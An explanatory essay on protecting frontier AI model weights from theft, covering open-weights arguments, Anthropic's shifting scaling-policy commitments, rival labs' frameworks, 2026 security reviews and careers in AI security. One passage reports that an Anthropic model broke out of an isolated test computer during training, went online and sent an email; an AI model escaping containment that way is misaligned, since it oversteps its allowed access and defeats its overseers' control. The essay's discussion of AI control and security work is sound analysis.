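The debate leaves out people who want developers to publish weights for anyone to download. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that a company can run a model with published weights on its own machines, keep sensitive material in-house and pay a fraction of the price of a frontier model. The article reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks cheap, portable models help innovation by spreading AI to more firms. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since it sells chips to those firms. The article also reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella thinks the economic value of AI should reach beyond the few companies that build the models.

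Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, argued that weak security was a reason to release models openly. He wrote in July 2024 that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies were far from able to stop such a theft. He concluded that closing the models would not keep them from China but would deprive everyone else of them. Karnofsky started from much the same facts and concluded that companies should make theft harder. Zuckerberg's argument holds only if theft is nearly certain whatever companies do. It also barely addresses criminals and terrorists, who would find it much easier to download a model than to steal one.

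A second group, which includes Karnofsky, worries about who will end up controlling the models. He told Wiblin that even AI which does exactly what people want would be "very scary", because whoever leads could gain enormous power and might be a terrible person. Yet he also wanted people with good values to control more of the powerful systems and use them to keep law and order. Strong security helps whoever already has the weights, whether their values are good or bad. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who discussed how to regulate AI while distrusting governments on the show in July 2024, favoured cybersecurity because it helps people defend themselves. Someone who agrees with him could still object to a rule that locks the best models inside a few companies.

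Wiblin's coalition would probably support security at companies that have decided to keep their weights private, since hardly anyone wants criminals to take them. But it would split over a law requiring every frontier model to stay secure, because advocates of open weights oppose any rule that forbids publishing such models.

### Joseph and the promise to stop

In the absence of a licence, Anthropic had written rules for itself. Its responsible scaling policy, first published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. The company tests its models for those abilities. In the early versions each threshold came with a standard of protection, covering both theft of the weights and misuse by customers, and the standards went by the name of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. (These are Anthropic's own levels, and ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3.)

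Joseph, who led the training of Anthropic's models, liked the policy partly because it put safety work under the same commercial pressure as product work. If a model can't ship until its protections are ready, everybody at the company has a reason to get them ready.

The hard case is a model so capable that it needs protection from states, which RAND thought nobody could yet provide. Under the policy Joseph defended, Anthropic would then have to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Wiblin concluded that governments would have to act. One company's pause does nothing about other companies' models, which may be just as dangerous and easier to steal.

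### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, were fairly close to what Nevo recommended. Staff would lose standing access to the weights. To get temporary access, they would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. The company would also search its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

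Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it took effect. According to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), on 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote on which attackers ASL-3 had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

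Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company could meet the amended ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors with legitimate access, employed at data-labelling firms, had exploited a flaw to get into models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic closed it on the day an outsider reported it. The contractors took no weights, but the episode is more worrying because they were hardly the sophisticated insiders mentioned in the footnote.

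Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The previous version had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argued that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

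Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
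| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column unilaterally. It publishes a roadmap of security goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

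Its reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Karnofsky's reply to Wiblin about not training was similar. Theft adds another reason, because a thief who can choose between two similar models will take the less protected one, so expensive protection at only one company achieves little.

This stops being true when one company is clearly ahead, since its model is the one worth stealing. Anthropic has a separate commitment for that case. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether this scenario applies, and a company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that its rivals are far behind.

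Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and of controls that apply even to the chief executive. He objected that Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do, and he didn't think the new framework would make that happen. Joseph's own argument helps explain why he has a point. The old promise made security urgent because failure would have stopped the company's main business, whereas missing a roadmap goal causes some embarrassment. But a promise to do something that RAND considered impossible was always likely to end in a very long pause or a rewrite.

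### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies' policies already included similar conditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capability. For the next category, "Critical", OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

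Google DeepMind tied its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's security levels in February 2025. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. It warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

By early 2026, each of the three companies had made at least part of its protection depend on what its competitors did. If each waits for the others, none of them has to reach SL4, even though two of the three call it the right target. Karnofsky's licence would avoid this by binding all of them at once, at least within one country.

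### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for states, including China. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL3), according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. The reviews also identified a potential for catastrophic misuse, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

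Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is serious by RAND's own standards, because outsiders can't test each layer of defence separately. A reviewer without access might miss good defences that a company keeps secret, or holes that only its staff know about. The exact level is therefore uncertain, and the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 shouldn't carry much weight.

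Anthropic had already conceded the broader finding in August, however, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers. According to Faisal, the company said in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days, and that no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic had removed the same insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers in May 2025, which fits a rating slightly below SL3.

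AI companies have been taking steps to improve their security. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies now target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

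The delay shows that Anthropic will still hold back a model when no rule forces it to. But the new safeguards are meant to prevent unauthorised hacking, which probably refers to models hacking other people's systems more than to theft of the weights. Six weeks is also far shorter than the roughly five years that RAND thought companies might need to develop defences against the strongest states.

Rosen said better protection would involve isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees reach sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models, so a company risks falling behind if it adopts them and its competitors don't. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly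 be required to do a lot more".

Requiring SL4 at once would stop every leading American developer, if Anthropic is right that none of them can hold off the attackers SL4 is meant to guard against. A workable rule would have to raise the standard in stages. It would also need the kind of government help Rosen asked for, including classified threat assessments and specialist staff.

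## The case for a career in AI security

The show's security interviews usually ended with advice on joining the field. The argument behind that advice is older than both of the long episodes on model theft. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made it in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Both worked at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's grant-maker. Their reasoning comes down to four claims:

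1. Poor security at AI developers makes a catastrophe more likely.
2. Too few able security people work on the problem.
3. People can learn the skills in ordinary security jobs and then bring them to AI.
4. One more such person makes a real difference, because the job would otherwise stay empty or go to someone less suitable.

They argued that theft could intensify a race between developers and leave less time for safety research, besides putting advanced AI into the wrong hands. They also saw a use for security experts in research, since new cryptography might let rival states check how each other's chips are used.

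Their evidence of a shortage came from their own hiring. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had not found one when they wrote. Candidates told them it was a seller's market, in which good people could lead large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's job had less prestige and didn't match a recognised job title, and the organisation knew too little about security to judge applicants well. It also worried that a hire would learn its grantees' weaknesses. Most of these problems were specific to Open Philanthropy, so its failed search is weak evidence of whether an AI company could fill an ordinary security post.

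Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risk could then use between 3 and 15 security experts. They thought the number would probably pass 25 within ten years, and that more than 75 was "plausible". So they were looking for a few dozen unusually suitable people, and anyone who didn't get one of these jobs would still have a well-paid trade.

### How the recommendation changed

In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), 80,000 Hours ranked security among the highest-impact careers it had studied. AI companies had told it that the roles were important and hard to fill. Its career review, "Information security in high-impact areas", also covered other targets, such as biology laboratories and political campaigns.

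80,000 Hours' current review, *AI security*, came out after Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026. It recommends the path to a much narrower group, mainly people who already have security experience, and advises them to start applying straight away. They can learn what they need about AI on the job, whereas security skills take years to build.

This nearly reverses the 2019 plan. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who already worried about catastrophe to train in security, perhaps at Google or the NSA. The current review recommends that security professionals learn about AI, on the grounds that the problems are too urgent to wait for people to retrain. For beginners, it suggests mastering one narrow subfield quickly or joining a research fellowship.

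The work the review recommends includes AI control and verification, as well as preventing theft. AI control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it works against its owners. Verification means checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI. The review leaves out conventional security jobs that merely use AI tools, because plenty of people already do them.

### Why AI companies can't simply hire

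Karnofsky said the objection he heard most was that security is an established industry, so AI companies should just hire its best people. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, he answered that hiring for security is "a nightmare". He had once asked a security professional to look out for candidates, who laughed at him because everyone asked for that and all the good people already had exciting, well-paid jobs.

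Karnofsky acknowledged that AI might one day become so important that its companies could hire whoever they liked. That day is closer now. OpenAI is recruiting from the CIA, and frontier companies "pay a lot", according to the current review. But he also argued that a company can't add security overnight, because it has to build its habits and systems around security years in advance.

High pay weakens the claim that one more person matters. If several strong candidates want a job at Anthropic, the one who gets it adds only what the runner-up would not have. Zabel and Muehlhauser acknowledged this but said a recruit could do a lot of good if they were better than their replacement or understood AI's dangers better. A recruit probably makes a larger difference in government, which pays less. The current review gives a recent reason to want experts there. American officials forced Anthropic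 to disable Fable within days of its release, in a response the review calls haphazard.

Employers who care about preventing catastrophe often want staff who share that concern, which favours 80,000 Hours' readers. But Sella Nevo described spies who recruit people by appealing to their beliefs, and strong convictions about AI may make someone easier to recruit this way.

Bruce Schneier said he had plenty of technology, but it didn't make economic sense for companies to use it. Where that is the obstacle, one more engineer achieves little until a law or a large customer changes the company's incentives.

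### What guests told listeners to do

Nevo divided the work into technical and policy jobs. Technical staff build secure systems or test how well models can hack. Policy staff need to understand security deeply enough to write sensible rules, and he called the lack of them a key bottleneck for governments, think tanks and AI companies. In the transcript by Rodriguez and Harris, he said there is "an enormous need" for people who understand cyber and physical security. He particularly meant people willing to prepare for future models, since many experts already do routine security work.

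Nova DasSarma advised listeners who wanted to run computer systems to build a service and release it to the public, because real users do things no tester thinks of. Cloud companies often give newcomers about $200 of free computing, which is enough to start. Learners could get mentoring at a large company such as Google, or build systems from scratch at a start-up.

Wiblin asked her how illegal it was to break into an unimportant website for practice. "Very illegal and you shouldn't do it," she said. She recommended "capture the flag" sites instead, where the owners set up a series of systems for visitors to break into, each holding the key to the next. She also suggested reading public databases of known software flaws, which often include a working example of an attack that exploits the flaw.

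Schneier disliked being asked for the best path in security, a field that includes mathematics, hacking, policy and dealing with users. He thought people would do more good in work that excited them than in work somebody else had ranked higher, and even suggested taking "a random path" and seeing what was interesting. This advice differs from the approach of 80,000 Hours, which ranks careers, and it suits a student better than someone trying to help before powerful AI arrives.

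Whether ordinary security experience carries over to AI depends on the job. The current review points out that early research on AI control missed useful ideas from sandboxing, an established way of running a program in isolation. People who had built sandboxes could have contributed. The Forum post *Information security become a hacker not a consultant* describes a much less useful job, in which its author mainly learned to produce slides and get through administration faster. The author recommends studying independently instead.

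### Whether security work speeds up AI companies

A security engineer also helps an AI company succeed. At Anthropic, DasSarma both guarded the company's systems and got more computation out of its chips. When Wiblin asked whether her work might advance AI's capabilities more than she wanted, she said, "I think there's a chance."

Wiblin described people who think the current kind of machine learning can never be made safe and may soon produce systems able to do real damage. They want the whole field to slow down while researchers look for another approach. In their view, an engineer who makes a leading company faster or more secure is helping it move in the wrong direction.

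DasSarma had some sympathy for the idea that large language models can't be made safe, but said it wouldn't change what she did. At worst, she thought, her work reduced harm by giving people more time to develop alternatives. She also thought that if careful people refused to work at companies building these models, the research would go on without them, as it would under an American ban.

Her point about time is more convincing for security than for the rest of her job, because making theft harder delays thieves, while using chips more efficiently brings stronger models sooner. But a good security team can also bring releases forward, since under the policy Nick Joseph defended, Anthropic couldn't release a model until its protections were ready.

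Whether the security work helps therefore depends largely on what the company would do without the extra staff. If it would release the model anyway with weaker protection, the work probably makes the world safer. But if it would wait until the protections were ready, the people who finish them share responsibility for the release. In February 2026, Anthropic softened its promise to pause, which suggests that competition would make a long wait unlikely.

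The current review doesn't include this objection among its downsides, though it lists frontier companies first among employers. Someone who accepts the objection could still work on verification, or on security policy at a think tank or government institute.

### Whether recruiters overstate the need

Several people making this case were also hiring. Nevo said RAND wanted both technical and policy staff, and the notes to his episode advertised a security analyst job. DasSarma had openings at Anthropic and at her nonprofit, Hofvarpnir Studios. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim urged effective altruists to prioritize security. Ladish was on Anthropic's security team at the time. Employers benefit from a larger pool of applicants even when they have few jobs, while most of the burden falls on the applicants they reject.

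DasSarma's numbers were modest, so she is less likely to have exaggerated. She thought Anthropic could easily absorb another four or five people doing her kind of work, and Hofvarpnir wanted one junior engineer. Nevo's "enormous" is harder to check. Schneier spoke of hundreds of thousands of unfilled jobs, but his figure covered the whole American economy in 2019.

When 80,000 Hours released its compilation in March 2025, its job board listed 91 security roles among 825 openings, or 11%. Those 91 roles already exceeded the 75 jobs that Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought plausible by 2029. But the board also lists jobs that mainly build skills, so the comparison makes their forecast look better than it should. The board's staff choose what to include, so the 11% partly reflects their priorities. A count of vacancies also doesn't show how many qualified people applied.

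*We need non cybersecurity people too*, written by a mentor who advises effective altruists on technology careers, suggests that enthusiasm for security may have gone too far. After the community began to pay more attention to security, people often asked how to retrain as specialists. The mentor replies that an oversupply of specialists would not be ideal, and that AI safety also needs people who run ordinary computer systems. DasSarma would probably have agreed, since she called infrastructure "super in demand" and thought too few people wanted to work on it.

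### AI and the demand for security staff

In 2023, 80,000 Hours cited a US government projection that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. AI could do little of an analyst's work in 2021. It now finds thousands of software flaws and writes proofs that programs won't crash, so the projection is a poor guide to employment in 2026.

The best recent evidence is the current review, which reports a shortage of people across AI security. The shortage it describes is worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and among people who know both security and machine learning. It also forecasts growing commercial demand. The review is a recruiter's account with no vacancy counts or pay figures, so it can't show whether AI has raised or lowered the total number of security jobs.

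Still, the gaps it names are plausible. AI that checks code can't inspect a chip for tampering or decide whom a company should trust with its weights. AI has also created security work. According to the review, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated test computer during training, got online and sent an email. Somebody has to build better containment. The backlog of flaws that AI has found and nobody has fixed also suggests more work for people, at least until AI can do more of the fixing. Junior staff who mostly run routine checks have more reason to worry. That would fit the review's preference for experienced people, though the reason it gives is urgency rather than automation.

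### Whether the episodes changed anyone's career

80,000 Hours' main published reviews and surveys don't show that either episode moved anyone into AI security. Their figures cover whole programmes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports about 375,000 hours of listening and watching in 2024, and says that 142 people found jobs or other opportunities through its job board that year. It doesn't say how many of those 142 people went into security or had heard DasSarma or Nevo.

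Surveys suggest that 80,000 Hours as a whole influences careers. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. In its own 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents considered it the most influential resource of its kind for their careers. The 61% figure is probably too high, because the organisation promoted the survey on its podcast and emailed people who had credited its staff with helping them get a job.

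The effect of one interview would be hard to measure. Staff at 80,000 Hours, discussing its 2021–2022 review, said people took about two years on average from first hearing of the organisation to making an important career change. At that pace, many listeners who discovered it through Nevo's August 2024 episode would not have changed jobs until 2026, after the period its latest review covers. The staff also said that their detailed case studies were confidential, and that people may exaggerate how much 80,000 Hours helped them when it is the one asking.

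The one clear example of the argument influencing someone's career comes from the 2019 post rather than the podcast. A reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday.
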